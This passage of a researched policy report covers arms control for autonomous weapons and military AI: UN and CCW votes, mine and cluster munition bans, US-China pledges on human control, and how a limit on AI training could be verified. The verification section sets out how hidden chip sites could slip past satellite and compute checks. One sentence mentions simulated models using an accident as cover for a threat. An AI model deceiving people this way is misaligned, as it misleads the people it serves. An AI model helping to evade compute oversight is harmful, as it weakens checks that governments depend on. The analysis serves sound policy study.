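The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more clearly how isolated the opponents are. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee supported a resolution asking CCW members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee passed a stronger resolution, which urged CCW members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, so its opposition is recent and a later administration could reverse it.

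### Three ways forward

One option is to stay in the CCW and settle for a weak text that the military powers would accept. Such a text could still be of some use to rivals. If American and Russian officers share a definition of an autonomous weapon, and both expect it to have a means of deactivation, they have a common basis for discussing an accident. The danger is that governments will treat the weak text as final.

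Another option is a strong treaty without the major powers. It could include the ban on unpredictable weapons and perhaps the one on targeting people. It would do very little for crisis stability between the United States, Russia and China, because those countries would not have agreed to any limits and their machines could still react to one another in a confrontation. Its benefits would have to come from protecting civilians and slowing the spread of the weapons to other armies.

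If the UN talks produce no treaty and other states don't make one without the major powers, the remaining limits will be the laws of war and each government's own policy. Armies would then set the norms through practice, and later negotiators would have to ask them to give up weapons they already own.

Fewer states support moving the talks out of the CCW than the 163 that voted for the resolution, which urged members to negotiate inside it. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to one, though states that are "open to" one can still be quite cautious. South Africa wants treaty negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere. Singapore argued that a treaty without the countries that have the most capable weapons would hardly be effective.

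Still, states have adopted an arms treaty by majority vote before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. But almost every state had already accepted that text, and supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no text with comparable support.

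### How the mine and cluster bomb talks left the CCW

Governments have twice negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW. In May 1996 its members could agree only on tighter rules for antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them or touching a wire. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. The negotiators could vote, so no country had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

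The cluster munition talks followed the same course. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, many of which fail to explode and can later kill people who find them. After the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started its own. Wan and colleagues list four ways these differed from the CCW talks: participants committed to the goal before they began, they had a deadline, they could vote, and campaign groups took part. Governments adopted the treaty in May 2008.

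The United States then tried to bring the subject back to the CCW. In 2011 it backed a weaker protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many newer ones for years. American officials said this would immediately outlaw more than two million of their own country's cluster munitions. Russia and China could have joined the protocol. About 50 states, most of them members of the stronger treaty, rejected it because they thought a second standard would legitimise the newer weapons.

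They may have been right about the stigma, but their refusal left the largest owners of these weapons with no new limit at all. States that write a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same decision if Washington later offers a modest one.

### What the bans changed

About 160 states now belong to the mine treaty and about 110 to the one on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have stayed out of both.

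Members have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, as they promised. They have also destroyed all the cluster munitions they declared, a total of 1.49 million containing 179 million bomblets. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the campaign against landmines, now lists about a dozen that still make them or may do so. Governments have almost stopped trading the mines openly.

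Stockpiles outside the Mine Ban Treaty are harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor estimated that non-members held about 160 million antipersonnel mines in 1999 and under 50 million in recent years. But the 1999 figure included 110 million for China, which later reported having fewer than five million, so much of the apparent fall may come from correcting that estimate.

The number of people recorded as killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. By 2024 it was back above 6,000, mainly because of newer wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The count includes vehicle mines, homemade mines and unexploded shells, so neither the fall nor the rise measures only the treaty's effect. Much of the improvement came from clearance, which the treaty helped by giving each affected member a deadline and donors a reason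 to pay.

### What the holdouts did

The United States provides the best evidence that a ban can restrain a state that hasn't joined it. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, US forces had only one documented use of antipersonnel mines, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2016 the Obama administration stopped supplying cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis used them in Yemen. A few months later Textron, the last American company making them, announced that it would stop, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. Cluster bombs were still legal in the United States, so Textron's decision is difficult to explain without the stigma attached to them.

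Some of this restraint came before the treaties, though. Congress halted exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa signing. The same campaign produced both the American policy and the treaty, so the treaty does not explain all the restraint that followed. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, that the mine ban nonetheless changed what even the largest countries outside it felt able to defend in public.

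Russia has laid antipersonnel mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale since its full-scale invasion in 2022, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, though it still felt it had to defend these transfers and promised that the mines would go inert after a limited time. Myanmar never joined the mine ban treaty, and its army has laid mines every year since monitoring began.

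The stigma influenced states that had not joined when they had little to lose, but mostly failed to restrain them when they thought they needed the weapon. This is close to Gray's complaint that arms control works best when it is least needed. That complaint does not account for the civilians spared in quieter years, and a treaty can be worth signing even if it fails in the worst war in Europe for 80 years. But this record gives little reason to hope that Russia or China would hold back autonomous weapons in a war with an equal.

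### Russia's neighbours leave

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It then joined Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland in leaving the mine treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five countries border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad, and they argued that they could not deny their soldiers a weapon that Russia used freely. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine treaty.

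Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The treaty allows withdrawal, which normally takes effect after six months, but a country at war stays bound until the war ends.

These cases support the claim that such bans disarm only the states that honour them. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012, and now has to buy or build new ones. The treaty did not lead Russia to destroy any. Ukraine, as a member, was supposed to do without a weapon that Russia used against it every day.

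The damage was smaller than the claim suggests. The treaty did not ban vehicle mines, which were a large part of the reason Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Nobody attacked Finland during the years it went without antipersonnel mines. The Finnish government could also see the danger growing and leave the treaty with six months' notice, unlike the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who did not know that the Soviet Union was cheating.

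In one respect, states would give up more by joining an autonomous weapons treaty than by joining the ban on antipersonnel mines. Substitutes for those mines include artillery and anti-vehicle mines, but there are few substitutes for a drone that keeps working under jamming. How much this matters would depend on the treaty's terms. Under the two-part approach, a member could keep autonomous drones for use against tanks, ships and radars if it limited them properly, and would lose only those it could not use lawfully anyway. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would require members to give up more, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine. Poland or Finland would be most reluctant to accept this ban, although it is the part that would protect people most.

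Support for negotiations already varies with geography. Of the seven states that proposed them, only Belgium belongs to NATO, and none borders Russia. A treaty without the major powers would also need a clause, like the one in the cluster munitions treaty, that lets members fight beside allies who have not joined. Without that clause, few European governments could sign while their defence depends on the United States.

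### The same drone with and without autonomy

A ban on some autonomous weapons would be hard to verify by inspecting attack drones. An owner can make a drone with terminal guidance choose its own targets by loading a program that recognises them. The hardware can be identical, and the owner can remove the program before an inspection.

The mine ban treaty has dealt with a version of this problem for almost 30 years. A Claymore mine is a small box of explosive and steel balls on legs. The treaty permits it if a soldier watches the ground and fires it by wire, and bans it only if a tripwire is attached so that the victim sets it off. Members report each year on what they keep, and some explain how they have altered their Claymores so that a tripwire will not fit. The treaty allows for fact-finding missions, but members have not needed them to keep it going.

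Unlike tripwires, however, software may leave no evidence on the ground. Jamming offers a partial test, because if a drone loses its radio link and still hits something, software must have steered it. But the same is true of a lawful drone whose pilot had already locked on to the target, so a single strike doesn't prove a violation. A few hundred drones that fly far beyond radio range and each find a moving truck would be much harder to explain. Captured drones can also provide evidence if engineers read the software before it erases itself. These methods are better at exposing widespread use than occasional violations, and they work only after the weapons have been fired.

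Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed a more systematic method in 2013. It would work roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, which target the operator chose and when.
2. A computer reduces the record to a short code. Any later change to the record would produce a different code.
3. The state promptly sends the code to a treaty body, which learns nothing about the operation from it.
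4. If a strike looks suspicious, the body asks for the record, calculates its code again and compares the two.

Under this system, a state could not secretly change a record after sending its code. It could still fake the record beforehand, or send nothing and deny that the drone was its own. The record would also prove only that somebody pressed a button, so the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza would still have produced valid records.

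All such methods depend on weapons that record their decisions. Ireland told the September meeting that the chair's June draft had recognised the need for this, under the name of traceability, but that the experts' final text had left it out. The omission removed the most practical starting point for checking compliance with anything the CCW agrees in 2028.

Verification would matter less in a treaty without the major powers, because members such as Austria and Mexico do not fear each other's drones. They would worry about armies outside the treaty, which would not have to give them records and might not hide what they were doing.

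## Unverified promises to keep humans in control

The United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in military AI, have agreed little about it beyond a political promise that nobody can check, which is the weakest kind of agreed constraint.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before their new round of talks in 2026.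 The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

The Lima statement is narrower than the rule the United States had already set itself. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so software could still warn of an attack and draw up the president's options. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have complied, since it left the final launch to an officer in a bunker.

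Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held a session shortly before the leaders met in Washington that September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

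*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the channel. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The difference could matter to a duty officer, because most people in the field use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than the software in a drone, and neither announcement defines an incident.

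Trump's remarks that week gave little sign that he valued the arrangement. Before the talks, he said that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice) (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Afterwards, he told reporters that he would rather not cooperate with China on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

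### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

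No written statement released after the talks contains this pledge. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails on superintelligence but had not discussed what those would be. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is Xi's proposal rather than a joint commitment, and it does not mention armed forces. He had used the same phrase in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. The nuclear declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on the day of the Shenzhen meeting does not cover AI.

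Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, and nothing in the Chinese account contradicts him. But a treasury secretary commands no armed forces, and Chinese officers have no published wording of the pledge to follow. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could resolve part of the uncertainty by publishing a one-sentence pledge in both languages.

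They would have to choose the sentence carefully, because Bessent gave more than one version. Besides "any military decisions" and "major military actions", he told CNBC that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". These versions would have very different effects:

| Case | A person must be involved in any military decision | A person must be involved in launching a major operation |
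|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences fire automatically at an incoming missile | Banned, unless switching them on counts | Allowed |
| An officer spends 20 seconds approving a target that software suggested | Allowed | Allowed |
| A drone chooses its own targets in a war that a president ordered | Banned, unless sending it out counts | Allowed |
| Software attacks another navy without orders | Banned | Banned, if the attack counts as major |

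The American attack on Iran in February would have complied with the weaker version even if software had chosen every target after the president gave the order.

The word "involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person picks each target, approves a suggestion, watches and can stop the machine, or only turns it on. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, so a strict reading of Bessent's words would change American policy. He announced no such change, and it is more likely that both governments promised something they were already doing.

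### Declarations with more signatures

The broadest American effort of this kind is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Biden administration published a first version in February 2023 and a revised one that November. Endorsing states say they will review new systems for legality, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, train staff not to trust software too readily, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also say they will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not.

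The declaration developed alongside a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced its own non-binding document:

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
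| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of these promises. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35 states that endorsed the text in A Coruña. It called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing, and asked states to share information about their oversight where national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

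The American refusal is hard to reconcile with the non-binding document that the United States proposed nine months later at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Some delegates in A Coruña attributed the refusal to strained relations between Washington and its allies, which suggests that the text was not the only obstacle.

The history of the nuclear clause suggests that governments read the wording of these documents closely. The first version of the Political Declaration included a promise of human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States dropped the clause from the final version, and the Seoul summit restored it. China declined to endorse the Seoul document but accepted the shorter Lima statement two months later. China may have had other objections to the Seoul text, but the sequence fits a government willing to promise that a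 person would decide and unwilling to discuss what information software might give that person.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies provide the most encouraging precedent for limits without inspectors. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft shadowed one another so closely that some collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* scraped against two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

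The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail. Instead it gave captains rules of conduct:

- Keep far enough from a ship you are watching to avoid any risk of collision.
- Do not manoeuvre through the other side's formations.
- Do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships.
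- Use agreed signals to show what you intend to do.

The navies passed complaints through their attachés and met every year to review them, which kept most incidents away from politicians. The agreement was legally binding, unlike the Lima statement, but it had no inspectors or penalties.

Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the early 1980s, according to the figures usually quoted. The agreement does not account for the whole decline. The US Navy shrank from more than 900 ships in 1968 to about 530 in 1980, so Soviet crews had fewer American ships to harass, although the Soviet navy was also sailing more widely. Relations between the two governments had also improved by the time they signed.

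But the rules mostly held when relations later got much worse. During the Middle East war of October 1973, roughly 150 American and Soviet ships crowded the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. In 1985, well into a bitter new phase of the Cold War, the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. This is hard to reconcile with Gray's arms control paradox, because the two navies found the rules useful even though they were hostile to each other.

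The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea because Moscow disputed their right to pass through its territorial waters. The agreement was good at preventing accidents and reckless behaviour by captains, and that is the most a political promise about AI could achieve.

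### The record between the United States and China

China and the United States have tried to copy this arrangement, with poorer results. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea but set no detailed rules. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew landed in China, and American diplomats could not reach the right Chinese officials for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

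The American and Chinese defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. In 2014 they adopted rules for encounters at sea, similar to those of 1972, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Neither measure worked well when relations were bad. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

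Biden and Xi restored the military talks in November 2023, and the Pentagon then reported fewer risky intercepts. The 2014 and 2015 rules applied throughout, so they alone cannot explain either the earlier rise in these intercepts or the later fall. Chinese leaders seem to have used risky flying and unanswered calls to express displeasure.

The Soviet case was different partly because both superpowers sent fleets around the world and wanted them to travel safely. China mainly objects to American ships and aircraft patrolling near its coast at all. Rules that make those patrols safer also make them easier to continue, so China has a reason to keep the encounters a little dangerous.

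Military AI is closer to the Soviet case in one respect, because the United States and China are both building these systems and neither gains from an accident caused by its own software. The new incident channel could still fail, as the older telephone link did, if either government treats answering it as a favour. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. The November session of the dialogue was supposed to help build that habit. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, published on 19 November, includes a general call for more communication about AI risks but does not mention the dialogue or the channel.

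### Can a common rule prevent misreading?

Supporters of such promises can accept that the United States and China are only restating their plans. They argue that a rival still doesn't know those plans, and that a common rule makes unusual behaviour easier to interpret.

Suppose that two rival navies' uncrewed ships make 100 close approaches in a year, of which 95 are routine, four result from malfunctions and one is a real attack. If the navies then agree to keep their distance and 90 of the routine approaches stop, captains have nine harmless approaches to misjudge instead of 99. But each remaining approach is more alarming, because the chance that it is an attack has risen from 1% to 10%. The agreement still reduces the number of mistaken shots unless captains become more than 11 times as likely to fire at a harmless ship.

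This benefit depends on a rule about conduct that both crews can see. In 1972, captains could photograph a ship that came too close and bring the picture to the annual meeting, but a photograph cannot show whether a person approved a drone's attack or how long that person thought about it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is therefore a better precedent for a rule on how uncrewed ships behave than for what Bessent described.

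A promise to keep humans in control might make a malfunction more dangerous. If a Chinese commander believes that an American officer approves every American attack, a faulty drone that fires on a Chinese ship will look like a deliberate attack. Without the promise, the commander would have more reason to suspect the software. The promise would improve accountability by making it harder for a government to blame a machine for a deliberate attack, but it would also make a government that truthfully reported a malfunction harder to believe.

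An incident channel is the obvious remedy, and the promise would make it more valuable. Someone would still have to use it truthfully, and a leader might prefer to use an accident as cover for a threat, as some models did in the King's College London simulations. A call would be more convincing if the caller also took a step that a lying state would be reluctant to take, such as immediately pulling back its other uncrewed ships. Even then, automated systems could exchange many shots before anyone answered the call.

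### Who would pay for breaking the promise?

A government that breaks a public promise can lose credibility only if others find out. That would probably happen through leaks, captured weapons or an official inquiry, and the United States is much more exposed to these than China. American reporters learned within months that commanders had bypassed warnings before the Minab school strike. A similar failure in the Chinese armed forces could stay secret for years. Critics who say that weak agreements bind only the honest are partly right, although openness constrains the United States more than virtue does.

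How much a promise of human control would weaken the United States depends on what it requires. If it requires only that a person launch any major operation, the United States would give up nothing it wants and would be no worse off if China cheated. If people had to approve every attack, many drones would be useless when jamming cut them off from their operators, so no American government should accept that rule without a way to verify that China is following it.

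False reassurance does not look like a large danger between the two governments at present, since Washington remains wary of Beijing. Bessent praised the Shenzhen understanding, but said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The promise may be more reassuring to legislators and the public, who could hear that Trump and Xi have dealt with killer robots and stop asking for anything firmer.

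The Lima statement, the sceptics' best example, probably changed no plans, because neither the United States nor China is known to have wanted software to launch nuclear weapons. But the promise could still discourage a future leader from automating a nuclear threat, as in the scenario put to British members of parliament. Such a threat works only if the opponent knows about it, so the leader would have to announce that he had broken his country's promise.

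A government could still secretly build an automated system to make sure it can retaliate after losing its leaders. The Soviet Union kept such a system, Perimeter, largely hidden for years, and the Lima statement would do little to expose another one.

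## A verified limit on AI training: how much checking would be enough

Outsiders cannot see whether a person approved a drone's attack, but they can see the large data centres that developers need to train the most advanced AI models. Several researchers have therefore proposed that the United States and China limit large training runs and check each other's compute.

The mildest limit would only require each government to declare its largest training runs in advance. A cap would ban runs above a certain size, and a pause would stop work on more capable models for a time. The most detailed plan for a pause is *AI 2040*, a scenario known as Plan A, which AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Gan (2026) summarises its terms in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under the plan, Washington and Beijing make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches the best human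 experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited ones.

Neither government has adopted the idea. But according to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research with other countries. IFP wants American officials to use their dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking. Chinese and Western scholars reviewed the possible methods together that November and found that they vary in maturity and need more testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

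### What a training limit would miss

A training limit matters for military AI because armed forces are starting to use the largest models. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies, and expect the leading models to be added to existing military tools, as Claude was to Maven. The models can also help attack computers. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any such limit, note in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in April 2026. A government that fears its rival's next model will find such flaws first has a reason to race, and a limit on training would address that fear.

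A training limit would have changed little in the wars of 2022 to 2026. A drone's terminal guidance runs on a small onboard computer, and Ferguson points out that falling chip prices make it cheap to put capable AI in every drone. The company Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that anyone can download. Armed forces could also keep adapting any model that existed when the limit took effect. The limit could improve arms race stability, but it would do little for civilians near a target or for two navies whose machines react to each other.

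A limit on training would also restrict civilian AI, because the same models serve hospitals and software companies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, in which states may want to limit a costly military competition without giving up the technology's civilian uses.

### What inspectors could find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three jobs: watching declared data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that a government has hidden. They expect declared sites to be manageable because inspectors can have the power cut if they cannot settle a doubt. New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory those processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the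 most advanced lithography machines.

Hidden chips are the weak point in verifying a limit on AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too, but about a million could still be unaccounted for.

Satellite images reveal large data centres more reliably than small ones. In one test, software that classified satellite images found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four that drew less. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government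 tries to hide them.

How much this matters depends on where negotiators set the limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a maximum for a single training run, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A common outside estimate is that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how quickly a hidden site could exceed three of these limits if each H100 chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its nominal maximum.

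| Limit on one run (operations) | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

Satellites alone could not enforce the lowest limit, because much smaller sites could also break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes that limit, would rely on chip tracking and would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s. Under a limit of 10²⁷, inspectors could miss a site of 10,000 chips and still have years to find it.

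A government would need a discreet power supply for a larger site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Researchers have also considered data centres on the sea floor, but according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), their feasibility at the necessary scale is unclear.

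Spreading a training run across ordinary devices looks much harder. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one such model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. But this does not rule out linking a few dozen hidden sites that each hold 1,000 advanced chips.

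Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. They put the cost of verification hardware at perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new centre. The 1% of compute outside large data centres is equivalent to about 200,000 of today's advanced chips, enough for two of the larger hidden sites in the table if one government could gather them all. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that substantial uncertainty remains about covert projects.

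Any fixed limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but then smaller hidden sites could break it. They could instead restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, which would have to cover what scientists do as well as which chips they use.

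### How likely must detection be?

Inspectors can deter cheating without finding every violation, as long as the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain. A repeated version of the earlier security dilemma game shows how large that risk must be.

Each state still gets 3 a round if both comply, 1 if both race, and 4 if it cheats while the other complies. It values each round at 0.9 times the one before. If inspectors detect cheating, both sides race forever.

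Permanent compliance is then worth 3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² and so on, which adds up to 30. Permanent racing is worth 10. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p* in each round, a state that cheats once expects

4 + 0.9 × [10*p* + 30(1 − *p*)] = 31 − 18*p*.

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when 31 − 18*p* ≤ 30, so *p* must be at least 1/18, or about 5.6%. The same threshold applies to a state that plans to cheat in every round. At that rate, such a state would have only a 44% chance of getting caught within ten rounds, but the threat of punishment still deters it because the loss from punishment is much larger than the gain from one round of cheating.

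If cheating yields 10 instead of 4, the required chance of detection rises to 7/18, or about 39%. If it yields more than 21, even certain detection at the end of the round comes too late to deter it. A government that thinks one secret training run could win the whole competition is in that position, and better inspectors would help only if they found the run before it finished.

Impatience also affects how much checking is enough. With the original payoffs, deterring a state that values the next round only half as much as the present one requires a 50% chance of detection. Leaders who expect the AI race to be over within a few years might be this impatient.

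These thresholds are much lower than Koopmanschap and Barten's standard, which is whether anyone can rule out a hidden site. Building a hidden site can still be not worth the risk for a government, even if inspectors might miss it this year.

If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state in 5% of rounds, the required detection rate rises only to about 13%, but two states that never cheat will probably be racing within 14 rounds. Negotiators would therefore want a step between an accusation and the end of the treaty, such as a quick visit to the suspected site, even though this step would give a real cheater more time.

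### Checks that could help an enemy

Even if imperfect checks are enough, states rarely agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspections reveal more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how someone might attack it. A deal therefore has to allow enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the deal. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions.

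In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, no matter how tempting cheating is, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Suspicion therefore explains why states fail to agree only if they also fear what inspectors will do with what they see.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, they argue, it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced Washington, which invaded in 2003. The invasion had other causes too, but the case shows how a state with no banned weapons can behave like one that is hiding them.

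The same trade-off helps explain why the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, which spies could count, while interwar efforts to limit armies and air forces failed. Britain refused the necessary inspections because they would have exposed its weaknesses, and France would not rely on German promises without inspections.

Spies could count large AI data centres too, but a limit on training would also require checks inside them. Daley writes that inspectors might learn, among other things, how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites support national security. A plan of a data centre's power and cooling would help anyone who wanted to disable it.

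Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a closed state more than an open one, because the open state's press and private companies have already published much of what inspectors would see. By this reasoning, China would probably have more military secrets to lose, while American companies would worry about theft of their methods.

They also point out that limiting a skilled nuclear state to 100 weapons needs less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. The same reasoning favours a declaration rule over a pause. A secret Chinese site with 100,000 chips could take the lead if everyone else had stopped training, but it would have to compete with millions of legal chips if the United States kept training openly.

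### Three inspections or seven

Daley's example of how checking can prevent a deal is the early 1963 talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and they had other disputes as well. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, and both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

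Daley stresses that no scientist had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The repeated game shows why science could not settle the number of visits. Suppose one of ten unexplained tremors in a year is a secret test. Three random visits have a 30% chance of finding it, and seven have a 70% chance. If the gain from cheating is 4, three visits are more than enough. If the gain is 10, deterrence requires a 39% chance, so three visits are too few but seven are enough. Two experts could agree on every seismic measurement and still support different numbers because they disagreed about how much a country would gain from a secret test.

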